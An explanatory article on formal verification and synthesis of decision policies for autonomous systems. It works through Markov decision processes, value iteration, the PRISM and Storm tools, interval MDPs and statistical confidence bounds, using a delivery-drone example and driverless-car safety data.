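# Formal verification and synthesis for AI decision making with scarce data and partial observability

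## What does it mean to verify or synthesise a decision maker?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Computer scientists developed it for circuits, programs and protocols, and in the 1980s they extended it to systems that involve chance, at first to prove randomised algorithms correct. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the field from there and describes a clear shift in recent years from checking finished designs towards computing decision rules that are correct by construction, above all for robots and other autonomous machines. Because such a machine picks its own actions in partly random surroundings, a proof about it needs a model of the surroundings, a description of how the machine chooses, and a requirement precise enough to calculate with.

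### A drone with two routes

A drone has to deliver a parcel to a landing pad. It can take a short route, which succeeds with probability 0.92 and otherwise ends in a crash, or a long route through a waypoint, where each of the two legs succeeds with probability 0.95.

The standard mathematical model for a problem like this is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, including an initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function P. For each state s and each action a available there, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. The drone's MDP has four states: start, waypoint, pad and crashed. At the start, the drone can choose between two actions. "Short" leads to the pad with probability 0.92 and to a crash with probability 0.08, while "long" leads to the waypoint with probability 0.95 and to a crash with probability 0.05. At the waypoint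 the only action is to fly on, which leads to the pad with probability 0.95 and to a crash with probability 0.05. The pad and crashed states are final. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. If a draining battery made later legs riskier, the modeller would have to include the battery level in the state, which is one reason realistic models grow so large.

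A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the information available so far. A general policy maps the whole history of states and actions to a probability distribution over actions, so it can use memory and randomise. The simplest policies are memoryless and deterministic, with one fixed action per state. The drone has exactly two of these, one for the short route and one for the long route. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains in the model, which becomes a Markov chain called the chain induced by the policy. The drone reaches the pad with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 in the chain for the long route and 0.92 in the chain for the short route.

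The remaining part is the requirement, or specification. Much of the field works with reach-avoid specifications, which require the system to reach a set of target states without first entering a bad one. For example, the drone must reach the pad without crashing, with probability at least 0.9. Temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until", is the usual notation for these and more elaborate requirements, such as inspecting zone 3 and then zone 1 without passing through zone 0.

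Most other branches of AI state their aims differently. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the aim is usually to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. Parker (2025), in *Verified Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, prefers temporal logic to such ad hoc reward schemes, partly because its numbers are easy to interpret. A value of 0.92 is the probability that the parcel arrives, whereas the meaning of a discounted reward of 0.92 depends on how the rewards were defined. Parker cautions that the probability is only as good as the model and the computation behind it.

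### Checking a policy, computing one, and trying one out

Verification takes an existing policy, whether written by hand, learned from data or produced some other way, and proves that it meets the specification in the model. For the drone, the proof is a single multiplication. The long route passes because it achieves 0.9025, which is more than the required 0.9, and the short route passes too. If the customer demands 0.91, the long route fails.

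Synthesis starts from the specification and computes a policy that meets it. A synthesis algorithm may return either route if the specification requires only a probability of 0.9, but it returns the short route if the specification requires the highest probability.

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines verification in an older and wider sense, as a proof that the specification holds under every policy the MDP allows. This definition makes sense when an adversary or an unpredictable scheduler makes the choices. The drone also passes this stricter test at the 0.9 level, because the worst it can do is take the long route. Checking one given policy is a special case, since the induced Markov chain has no choices left to quantify over.

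Testing, unlike verification or synthesis, means running the system or a simulation of it and counting what happens. Suppose an operator flies each route 100 times. The short route should deliver about 92 parcels and the long route about 90, but either count will commonly be off by about three, and the long route will come out ahead in roughly three out of ten such trials. The calculation on the MDP immediately shows that the short route is more likely to deliver, and it covers every possible run. This coverage matters more as systems grow. Parker describes an analysis of how two Bluetooth devices find each other that covered all 17,179,869,184 initial configurations of the model, too many for any test campaign, and exposed flaws in a simpler pencil-and-paper analysis.

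However, *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) points out that black-box testing typically needs only pairs of inputs and outputs, while verification by reachability analysis needs knowledge of the system's dynamics. Test flights also expose the system to real wind, including effects the modeller left out. A formal proof about a complex system is usually a proof about a model, as *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) stresses, and it applies to the real system only if the model preserves the characteristics relevant to the requirement. The claim in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) that formal methods eliminate the need for costly validation after the fact therefore calls for caution. Formal methods may remove the need to search the model for failures, but someone still has to check whether the model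 is accurate.

Statistical model checking falls between proof and testing. It simulates a model many times and reports an estimate with a bound on its statistical error. It works best on Markov chains, which have no unresolved choices, and over a limited number of steps.

### How value iteration finds the best policy

With two policies to compare, a pencil is enough. For reach-avoid specifications it is also enough to consider memoryless deterministic policies, since no use of memory or randomness can beat the best of them in an MDP. But a model with two actions in each of 100 states has 2¹⁰⁰ such policies, and no computer can try them all. Value iteration avoids the enumeration by working backwards from the goal. It keeps an estimate V(s) for every state, beginning with 1 for target states and 0 for all others. In each round it updates every state that is neither a target nor bad:

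V_new(s) = max over actions a of [ sum over next states s′ of P(s, a, s′) × V_old(s′) ]

After n rounds, V(s) is the best probability of reaching the target from s within n steps. On the drone the procedure runs like this:

| Round | Start | Waypoint | Pad | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 (short 0.92, long 0) | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.92 (short 0.92, long 0.9025) | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |

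In round 1 the long route still has an estimated value of 0, because the waypoint's estimate from the previous round was 0. In round 2 the route's estimate is correct, but it is still not the highest. Further rounds don't change the estimates, and the policy is to take the action that attains the maximum in each state.

The drone never returns to a state it has left, but value iteration is slower on models with loops. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, gives a five-state example. A player can gamble at even odds between the goal and a dead end, or take a patient route. The patient route makes progress from the start with probability only 0.1 per attempt, but it never leads to the dead end and always allows another try, so a player who always takes it reaches the goal with probability 1. Value iteration estimates this probability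 as 0.5 in round 2, then 0.54, then 0.576. From there the gap to the true value shrinks by only about 8 percent a round, so the estimates approach 1 but never reach it.

The computation has to stop somewhere, and for years tools stopped when a round changed the estimates by less than some tiny amount, which is unreliable. This rule can be made safe for discounted rewards, because discounting shrinks the error by a fixed factor every round. Verification deals with undiscounted probabilities, for which no such factor exists in general. Hartmanns and colleagues built a model to expose the problem. The player starts in the middle of a line, 20 steps from either end. One action moves the player a step outwards half the time and back to the start the other half. Another gives an immediate even chance of winning or losing. The best policy wins with probability 2/3, but two separate tools running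 value iteration with the naive rule reported 0.500, the probability of winning by taking the second action at once. They stopped too early because the benefit of moving outwards raised the estimate at the start by too little each round to keep the computation going.

The known fix is to compute a second sequence of estimates that approaches the true value from above, and to stop only when the upper and lower estimates nearly meet. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about a decade earlier. Linear programming is an alternative that treats the whole MDP as one optimisation problem. In theory it is exact and takes polynomial time, but it is often slower than iterative methods on models with more than a few thousand states. Linear programming solvers that used ordinary floating-point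 arithmetic also all gave wrong answers on large enough versions of the 20-step model. Solving with exact fractions gave the right answer but took longer. These are extreme cases, built to be hard. Still, a tool with an unsound stopping rule cannot guarantee the probabilities it reports, so a user has reason to ask which algorithm produced them.

### PRISM and Storm

Two free, open-source programs do most of this work in the research literature. Development of PRISM began in 1998 at the University of Birmingham, and Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024), in *PRISM*, count more than 400 case studies. Its current version, PRISM 4.11, appeared in October 2026. Storm, whose version 1.13.0 dates from May 2026, puts its emphasis on speed and also reads models in PRISM's language. Both take in a model and a specification. The drone's model fits in a few lines:

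```
mdp
module drone
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 start, 1 waypoint, 2 pad, 3 crashed
  [short] s=0 -> 0.92:(s'=2) + 0.08:(s'=3);
  [long]  s=0 -> 0.95:(s'=1) + 0.05:(s'=3);
  [on]    s=1 -> 0.95:(s'=2) + 0.05:(s'=3);
  [] s>=2 -> true;
endmodule
label "pad" = s=2;
label "crash" = s=3;
```

Each command gives a condition, then the possible outcomes with their probabilities. The query `Pmax=? [ !"crash" U "pad" ]` computes the highest probability that the drone reaches the pad without crashing first. The answer is 0.92, and the program can return the policy that achieves it on request. Replacing the question mark with a threshold gives a yes or no answer instead.

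Users often repeat this loop. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, demonstrate it on a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The model has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. They then fixed that policy, built the Markov chain it induces and computed the probability that the players pick all the cherries before the raven arrives. This probability is 0.77, compared with 0.91 under a policy computed for the cherries alone. A synthesised policy is correct for the specification it came from, but its performance on any other has to be checked separately.

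Mobile robots in offices and care homes have used policies generated with PRISM, and Parker reports hundreds of hours of autonomous operation. In a sea trial of underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors, PRISM policies outperformed the existing hand-designed ones.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The 0.08 and the 0.05 in the drone's model represent uncertainty. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds, using the example of an autonomous car. If engineers apply the same force to the car several times, it will not reach the same speed each time, because of small effects that nobody can realistically determine. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment that more data would not remove. If the engineers know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg, they have epistemic uncertainty, which is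 a lack of knowledge about something that has a definite value. They can reduce it by weighing the car more accurately.

A probability distribution suits the first kind, but whether it suits the second is disputed. Badings and colleagues argue that without information about which masses are likelier, there is no logical justification for treating the mass as random, and we can say only that it lies in the interval. They acknowledge that a Bayesian, who also uses probabilities to represent lack of knowledge, can treat it as random once such likelihoods are available. The choice matters in practice because a braking policy can look safe when averaged over an assumed distribution of masses, yet fail at 1,050 kg, which may be this car's actual mass.

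The two kinds of uncertainty also occur together. A crash rate of 0.08 on the short route describes aleatoric uncertainty. Doubt about whether that rate is 0.08 or 0.10 is epistemic uncertainty about an aleatoric quantity, and an ordinary MDP cannot represent it because it assigns each transition a single probability. If the short route's true success rate is 0.90, the drone should take the long route, which succeeds with probability 0.9025. The long route is also better if each of its legs succeeds with probability 0.96, since its overall success rate is then 0.9216, compared with 0.92 for the short route. Errors of one or two percentage points can therefore make the synthesised policy suboptimal, even though it was computed correctly.

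The board game shows the same sensitivity on a larger scale. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die vary by up to 1/36 around its nominal 1/6. This variation affected the chance of winning far more than the players' skill did. The best policy wins with probability 0.43 with the least favourable die allowed and 0.80 with the most favourable.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a pattern common to many specifications, in which the system assumes that some properties hold and guarantees others in return. The classical theory of MDPs assumes that the transition probabilities are exactly right and that the policy knows the current state at every step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) calls the first assumption restrictive and often prohibitive in practice, since most applications have to estimate the probabilities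 from data and can at best confine them to intervals. The second assumption is also unrealistic for a real drone, which has to infer from its sensors whether it has reached the waypoint.

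## Why is an accurate model of the environment so hard to get?

The success rates of 0.92 and 0.95 in the drone's model are assumptions. A real operator would have to estimate them from test flights, maintenance logs, simulations or an engineer's judgement, and the estimates would usually be slightly wrong. Some of the error is statistical and could be reduced with more data, but some would remain however long the operator kept flying.

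### Rare failures

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, independently of the other trials, and has just passed N trials without a failure. The chance of this is (1 − p)^N, which is small when p is large, so a tester can rule out every p for which it is below 5 percent. The largest remaining p solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, the solution is close to 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. A tester who always reasons this way will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty, which is what "95 percent confidence" means here. A hundred drone flights without a crash therefore show only that the crash rate is below about 3 percent. To establish a failure rate below one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

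In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. That is the best case, because cars only as safe as human drivers would probably kill someone within that distance. Estimating a death rate to within 20 percent takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, observed deaths, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95 percent confidence. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years to drive. Safer cars would take even longer to test because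 deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars were released to consumers.

Ten years later, the smaller of the two distances no longer looks impossible. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By its own figures, it had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. This is strong evidence, and Waymo could get it because serious injuries are more common than deaths and the difference is so large. But the figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not establish the rate of deaths alone. Waymo also drove most of these miles while carrying customers, after the release that a test was supposed to justify. And it assesses the readiness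 of each software release separately, since miles driven by an old release are evidence about a new one only if the two behave alike.

Failures as common as the drone's are easier to measure, but measuring them still takes many flights. By RAND's formula, an operator who wants to estimate the short route's crash rate of 0.08 to within 20 percent needs about 1,200 flights, which would wreck about 96 drones. Each leg of the long route, with a crash rate of 0.05, needs about 1,900 flights. The operator could then estimate the short route's success probability as between 0.904 and 0.936 and the long route's as between 0.884 and 0.922. These ranges overlap, so the operator still could not tell which route is better.

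### Outcomes that nobody has seen

All of this assumes that the operator knows which outcomes are possible and only has to count how often each one occurs. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of prior knowledge. In a white-box setting, the operator knows every transition probability. In a grey-box setting, the operator knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In a black-box setting, the operator doesn't even know which transitions are possible. The drone is a grey box if the operator knows that a short flight ends either on the pad or in a crash, and a black box if the operator can't rule out some other outcome, such as a landing on the wrong roof.

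The difference is fundamental when the specification has no time limit. Kueffner and colleagues explain it with a coin that is tossed forever. The probability that heads eventually comes up is 1 if heads has any positive chance on each toss, and 0 if heads is impossible. Now suppose the first thousand tosses are all tails. A coin with tails on both sides always produces this record, but a coin that shows heads once in a billion tosses almost always produces it too. The data can't distinguish the two coins, although the probability of eventually seeing heads is 0 for one and 1 for the other. A longer record doesn't help, because some smaller chance of heads would fit it just as well. Likewise, if a drone patrols indefinitely and has a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing on each lap, it is certain to crash eventually, even if its safety record so far appears perfect. No statistical method can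 overcome this problem, even one that is allowed to be wrong 5 percent of the time.

A deadline limits how much an unseen transition can affect the outcome. If the transition has probability at most q per step, it can change the probability of success over at most T steps by no more than T × q. For example, if a drone has a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing on each lap, its total risk over 1,000 laps is at most one in a million.

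When there is no deadline, analysts usually assume a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. If p_min is 0.01, then 300 trials of an action have a less than 5 percent chance of missing any particular possible outcome. This is the rule of three again, used here to conclude that an unseen outcome is impossible. With enough trials of every action, the analyst can list the possible transitions and then treat the system as a grey box. Kueffner and colleagues recommend this two-step approach. They note that an earlier algorithm, which worked directly from p_min and limits on the numbers of states and actions, needed an "astronomical" number of samples even on toy examples.

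The weak point is p_min. An engineer may have good physical reasons to believe that every relevant event happens, on average, at least once in a hundred flights, but cannot confirm this from the flight records. If some fault actually happens once in ten thousand flights, the analyst will probably leave it out of the model, and the proof will be about a model in which that fault cannot occur.

### Biased records and changing conditions

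More trials help only if the records are accurate. Suppose a faulty landing sensor logs one crash in four as a delivery. The short route's recorded success rate then settles at 0.94 instead of the true 0.92, and more flights make the operator more confident in the wrong rate.

Crash statistics contain large errors of this kind. As Waymo notes, the US road safety agency estimates that 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas driverless-car companies must report any contact that allegedly caused damage or injury. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reviewed 736 crashes that happened with the automation engaged. According to its article *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only 22 percent were likely serious enough for a police report. The institute could calculate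 a crash rate only for Waymo, because it had no mileage data for the other companies.

A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or vehicles. American police reports for 2022 cover 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's own rate counts vehicles, so comparing it with 1.9 instead of 3.3 overstates the fleet's danger relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.8.

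Waymo corrects for some of these problems by adjusting the injury rate for human drivers upward to allow for unreported crashes and weighting the human figures according to where its cars drive. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Neither set of records includes appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) also cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. A model fitted to such data might be accurate for Phoenix but useless for a snowy city.

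Data can also be unrepresentative because the analyst had no control over how it was collected. Kueffner and colleagues let the analyst choose actions while collecting data, but many applications have only a fixed batch of past records. If a cautious pilot flew the drone, the log contains few of the risky manoeuvres whose probabilities the safety analysis most needs.

Conditions may also change during data collection. Suppose the operator has flown the short route 1,000 times in summer with a crash rate of 0.08, and winter then doubles the rate to 0.16. After 100 winter flights, the pooled records will contain about 96 crashes in 1,100 flights, an estimated rate of 0.087. *Intelligent and Dependable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Jansen, 2023) describes a learning method that can adapt its probability intervals when the environment changes. But any such method has to give old data less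 weight, so it loses some of the precision those data provided.

### Systems too large to describe

The drone's model has only four states because it leaves out almost every detail. A model that tracks the drone's position on a 100 by 100 grid, 20 heights and 100 battery levels has 20 million states. A second drone in the same airspace squares the number, to 4 × 10¹⁴. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. It exhausts the available memory and computing time and multiplies the data needed. With five actions in each state and 300 trials of each action, the operator of a single drone would need 30 billion trials, unless the operator knows how the probabilities in different states are related.

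Compact data structures can greatly reduce the memory and time that verification needs. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*, the report of a 2024 seminar written by Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues, includes an example from Clemens Dubslaff, who verified the reliability of more than 10¹⁰ variants of an aircraft velocity controller with redundant components. The calculation took less than two hours on a standard computer because decision diagrams store only one copy of the parts that many variants share. However, the diagrams compress a model that already has its probabilities, so somebody still has to supply them.

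A camera is much harder to model. Even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 3,000 digits. A complete model would have to give the probability of each picture for every position of the drone and every kind of light. A working group at the seminar judged current formal methods "ill-equipped to handle high-dimensional inputs such as images", and added that it is difficult to model which images will occur. The group proposed reducing each image to a few relevant quantities and verifying the controller in terms of those, but how much error the reduction introduces is an open question.

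Robots that handle objects are also hard to model, even without a camera. According to Jansen and colleagues, it is often impossible to derive an analytic model of tasks that involve a lot of physical contact. Published successes can make progress look greater than it is because, as Jansen observes, case studies of safe reinforcement learning commonly use idealised problems with few dimensions.

### People who react to the system

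An MDP assigns fixed probabilities to the outcomes of an action. This is reasonable for wind, since a gust doesn't depend on how the drone flew last week, but people adjust to what a machine does. Jansen gives the example of a system that advises a human operator when to move a spacecraft to another orbit or avoid an approaching object. To predict what happens next, the modeller would need the probability that the operator follows the advice. This probability may well fall after a run of false alarms, in which case it depends on the policy that the model is supposed to help compute.

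The same thing can happen in traffic. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so its crash rates reflect the behaviour of other drivers as well as its own software. If those drivers came to expect a driverless taxi to brake for them, the rates could change even if the taxi did not. Data collected under one policy may therefore poorly predict how people will behave under another, and a modeller may have to allow for a range of human behaviour instead of estimating a single pattern.

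### How optimisation magnifies small errors

These difficulties would matter little if a slightly wrong model led to a slightly worse policy and an accurate estimate of its performance. Badings and colleagues warn that optimal policies are usually "highly sensitive to small perturbations" in the transition probabilities. The drone example only partly supports this. An error of two percentage points is enough to make the operator choose the long route when the short one is better, but this lowers the probability of delivery by only 0.0175. When two options are nearly equal, a small error can easily change which one is chosen, but the wrong choice makes little difference to the outcome.

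Estimation error also makes the predicted performance too optimistic. Suppose the operator flies each route 100 times, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and picks the route with the better record. Over many repetitions, the chosen route's predicted success probability averages about 0.929, while its true success probability averages about 0.915. Each frequency is unbiased by itself, but picking the higher one introduces a bias, because the route with the better record is more likely to have been lucky. The bias grows with more options. Among 20 routes that all have a true success probability of 0.9, the highest observed success rate after 100 flights each averages about 0.95. Value iteration takes a maximum of this kind in every state and passes the inflated values back to earlier states.

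Actions with little data are the most dangerous, since a few lucky trials can make them look perfect. If the operator adds a third route and its only three test flights succeed, its estimated success probability is 1, and a synthesis algorithm that treats the estimates as exact will choose it over the other two. At the 95 percent level, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success probability as low as 0.37. The optimal policy for the model therefore leads the drone towards places where the model overestimates the chance of success, and there are many such places when data are scarce.

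Small errors in a model's probabilities also add up to large errors over many steps. A patrol drone that crashes with probability 0.001 per lap completes 100 laps with probability 0.905. If the crash rate is 0.002, that probability drops to 0.819. Even 1,000 flawless laps do not rule out the higher rate at the 95 percent confidence level, yet a model built from those laps by simple counting would set the crash rate to 0 and the probability of completing the patrol to 1.

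Allowing for such errors can make a policy more cautious than necessary. Jansen compares three versions of the spacecraft model that differ only in how uncertain their probabilities are. The greater the uncertainty, the more conservative the policy has to be, even if the true probabilities turn out to be harmless.

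## How does a limited set of observations become a model with a guarantee?

A success rate of 0.92 is a more reliable estimate after 5,000 flights than after 50, but a model that stores only the rate omits this difference. Formal methods instead store a range for each probability, which is wide where data are scarce and narrow where they are plentiful. If the ranges are chosen properly, an analyst can state the probability that they all contain the true values. A policy that meets its specification in every model within the ranges then meets it in the real system with at least that confidence.

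### From counts to an interval MDP

The resulting model is an interval MDP, which has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP but gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. It represents every MDP whose probabilities lie within the bounds and add up to 1 for each action. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard way to learn one, which starts by counting transitions. If the system took action a in state s on N occasions and moved to s′ on k of them, the observed frequency of that transition is k/N.

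Each of the N occasions resembles the toss of a biased coin that lands heads when the next state is s′. By an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, the observed frequency differs from the true probability p by h or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nh²). Setting this expression equal to a permitted error g and solving for h gives the half-width of a confidence interval:

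h = sqrt( ln(2/g) / (2N) )

The interval from k/N − h to k/N + h, cut off at 0 and 1, fails to contain p with probability at most g, whatever p is. At g = 0.05, a half-width of h = 0.01 requires about 18,400 samples per transition. Halving the width requires four times as many, because h is proportional to 1/√N. If the system has never tried the action, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

A model contains many intervals, and the guarantee fails if any of them misses the true value. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), so the analyst divides the permitted error among the intervals. If the whole model may be wrong with probability 0.05 and has m intervals, each gets g = 0.05/m. The number of samples needed grows only logarithmically as g shrinks, so dividing the error among a million transitions instead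 of giving it all to one raises the number of samples per transition by a factor of less than five.

With probability at least 0.95, the interval MDP now contains the true system. Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the remaining width of the bounds. As with the rule of three, the procedure fails at most one time in twenty, and an operator cannot tell from the data alone whether it has failed. The 5 percent covers only the chance of unrepresentative samples, not errors from a faulty landing sensor or changes in conditions when winter arrives.

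If the true system lies inside the interval MDP, every policy performs at least as well in reality as its robust value, which is its performance in the worst MDP of the set. This bound holds for all policies at once, including one chosen after seeing the data, so it also protects against the bias towards lucky actions.

If a transition probability has a lower bound of 0, the worst case can omit that transition. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that this is harmless when the specification concerns only the probability of reaching a target. But for more complex temporal-logic specifications, whether the system satisfies the requirement can depend on which transitions are possible. Researchers then usually assume that they know which transitions exist and replace each lower bound of 0 with a tiny positive number.

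Related fields use the same method. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses it to analyse what would have happened under different actions, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality to programs that learn from a fixed batch of past data.

### The drone's choice flips

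Suppose the operator has flown the short route 50 times, with 46 deliveries, and each leg of the long route 1,000 times, with 950 successes on each. Treating these frequencies as exact probabilities gives the original model, which favours the short route.

The drone's model has three actions with uncertain outcomes: the short route and the two legs of the long one. Each action ends in success or a crash, so an interval for its success probability also fixes the interval for its crash probability, and three intervals are enough. For an overall confidence of 95 percent, each interval gets g = 0.05/3, so ln(2/g) is about 4.79. The half-width is sqrt(4.79/100) = 0.219 for the short route and sqrt(4.79/2000) = 0.049 for each leg.

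The short route therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.92 − 0.219, or 0.70. Each leg of the long route succeeds with probability at least 0.95 − 0.049 = 0.901, so the whole route succeeds with probability at least 0.901², or 0.81. An operator who wants the best guarantee now picks the long route. In a model this small, the worst case is the lower end of every success interval, but finding it in larger models requires a special form of value iteration.

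The long route has the better guarantee because the operator has measured its success rate more precisely. If the true rates are 0.92 and 0.95, choosing it lowers the actual probability of delivery by 0.0175 but raises the guaranteed probability from 0.70 to 0.81. After about 205 short flights with the same success rate, the short route would again be the better choice. A route with three successes in three flights, added to the model as a fourth action, has a guaranteed value of only 0.08, although an algorithm that used observed frequencies estimated its success rate as 1.

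Neither route provably meets the requirement of 0.9, although the short route might, since the upper end of its interval is 1. Using Hoeffding's inequality, the operator would need about 6,000 flights at the observed success rate to prove that it does.

### Getting more from the same data

Hoeffding's inequality is convenient, but it has to hold even for a fair coin, whose outcomes vary the most. The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, uses the exact binomial distribution instead. Its lower end is the smallest success probability at which 46 or more deliveries in 50 flights would still have probability g/2. Its upper end is the largest success probability at which 46 or fewer would. For the short route, the interval is 0.78 to 0.98, compared with 0.70 to 1 from Hoeffding's inequality. The lower bound for each long leg is 0.931, which raises the guaranteed value of the long route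 to 0.87. The number of flights needed to prove that the short route reaches 0.9 falls from about 6,000 to about 1,300.

The drone benefits so much because its success rates are close to 1. The difference is still large at ordinary confidence levels in the worst case, a frequency of one half. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that a 95 percent confidence interval with a half-width of 0.01 requires 18,445 samples with Hoeffding's bound and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson.

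Many popular intervals offer no such guarantee. The usual textbook interval approximates the binomial distribution by a bell curve, and after 50 flights without a crash it has zero width, which implies that a crash is impossible. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of statistical model checkers. For a fixed number of samples, five of the eight tools used an interval with a proven guarantee. When the user specified the precision and the tool determined the number of samples, only two of ten did.

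The methods so far bound each probability separately. An L1 ball bounds the whole distribution over next states. It contains every distribution whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies sum to at most sqrt(2 ln((2^m − 2)/g)/N), where m is the number of possible next states. With only two next states, as in the drone example, any error in the delivery probability comes with an equal and opposite error in the crash probability, so the ball reduces to Hoeffding's interval and would not tighten the drone's bounds.

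With more next states, the ball has the advantage that many small errors cannot all reach full size in the harmful direction, but it also grows quickly. With 50 next states and a permitted error of 0.05 for the action, estimating every probability to within 0.01 takes about 188,000 samples with the ball and about 38,000 with separate Hoeffding intervals. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) use separate intervals in *What Are the Odds?* for this reason.

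They then measured how many samples better statistical methods can save. Their baseline divided the permitted error evenly among all transitions and applied Hoeffding's inequality to each. When the task was to learn every probability in a model to a given precision, switching to Clopper–Pearson cut the number of samples by a factor of 1.2 to 1.44. This is less than the factor of almost two calculated above, because the advantage shrinks when many transitions share the permitted error. A Wilson score interval corrected for small samples performed almost identically. Budde and colleagues, who include all three of these researchers, still recommend Clopper–Pearson, because the corrected Wilson interval falls slightly short of its stated confidence for some probabilities near 0 or 1.

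The savings of up to two orders of magnitude come from a different task, finding only the probability of reaching a particular target. Many transitions then don't affect the answer, such as those in states from which success is certain, so the analyst need not allocate any of the permitted error to them. Meggendorfer and colleagues gave the baseline a fixed set of samples and noted how precise its answer was. They then gave their own method growing portions of the same samples until it was at least as precise. On nine benchmark problems, their method needed between 2 and 134 times fewer samples, and on six of them at least ten times fewer. In the most extreme case, a network protocol with a deadline, their answer from 455 samples was at least as precise as the baseline's from 61,140.

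One of their techniques merges transitions that always follow one another, as the two legs of the drone's route do. Suppose the operator had flown the complete long route 1,000 times and counted 902 deliveries. A single Hoeffding interval for the whole route would guarantee a delivery probability of at least 0.86, compared with 0.81 from separate intervals for the two legs. If two transitions are known to share the same unknown rate, the analyst can also pool their counts, which reduces the data needed.

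### Intervals that follow a changing environment

All these guarantees assume that the probabilities stay the same while the data come in. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, propose linearly updating intervals for cases in which they may not. The analyst starts with a prior interval for each probability, from l to u, and a strength n, which says how many observations the prior is worth. After N new trials with k occurrences of the transition, the new bounds are

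l_new = (n × l + k) / (n + N)  and  u_new = (n × u + k) / (n + N)

and the strength increases by N. In fact the analyst sets two strengths, a low and a high one. The update uses the high strength as long as the new frequencies agree with the current intervals, and the low one when they fall outside. Conflicting data thus count for more, and the new interval need not lie inside the old one.

The experiments used a prior interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999, with strengths of 5 and 10. With these settings, the drone's 46 deliveries in 50 flights give an interval from 0.767 to 0.933, much narrower than Hoeffding's. The 950 successes in 1,000 flights on a long leg give an interval from 0.941 to 0.950.

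Suilen and colleagues let the intervals adapt by capping the strengths, which limits how much old data can outweigh new data. In the earlier example, there were 80 crashes in 1,000 summer flights and 16 in 100 winter flights, when the true crash rate was 0.16. After the summer, the interval for the crash rate is 0.079–0.089. Without a cap, the winter flights move it only to 0.087–0.096. With the strengths capped at 50 and 100, they move it to 0.133–0.136, which is still too low but much closer to the true rate.

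Suilen and colleagues tested this on a chain of 30 states, in which one action usually moves the system forward and another usually sends it back to the start. Between the 100th and the 100,000th run, they swapped the two actions' probabilities. Of the methods they compared, only linearly updating intervals led to the best policy both before and after the swap, and lower caps made the recovery faster. They left out PAC intervals because a PAC guarantee loses its meaning when the probabilities change.

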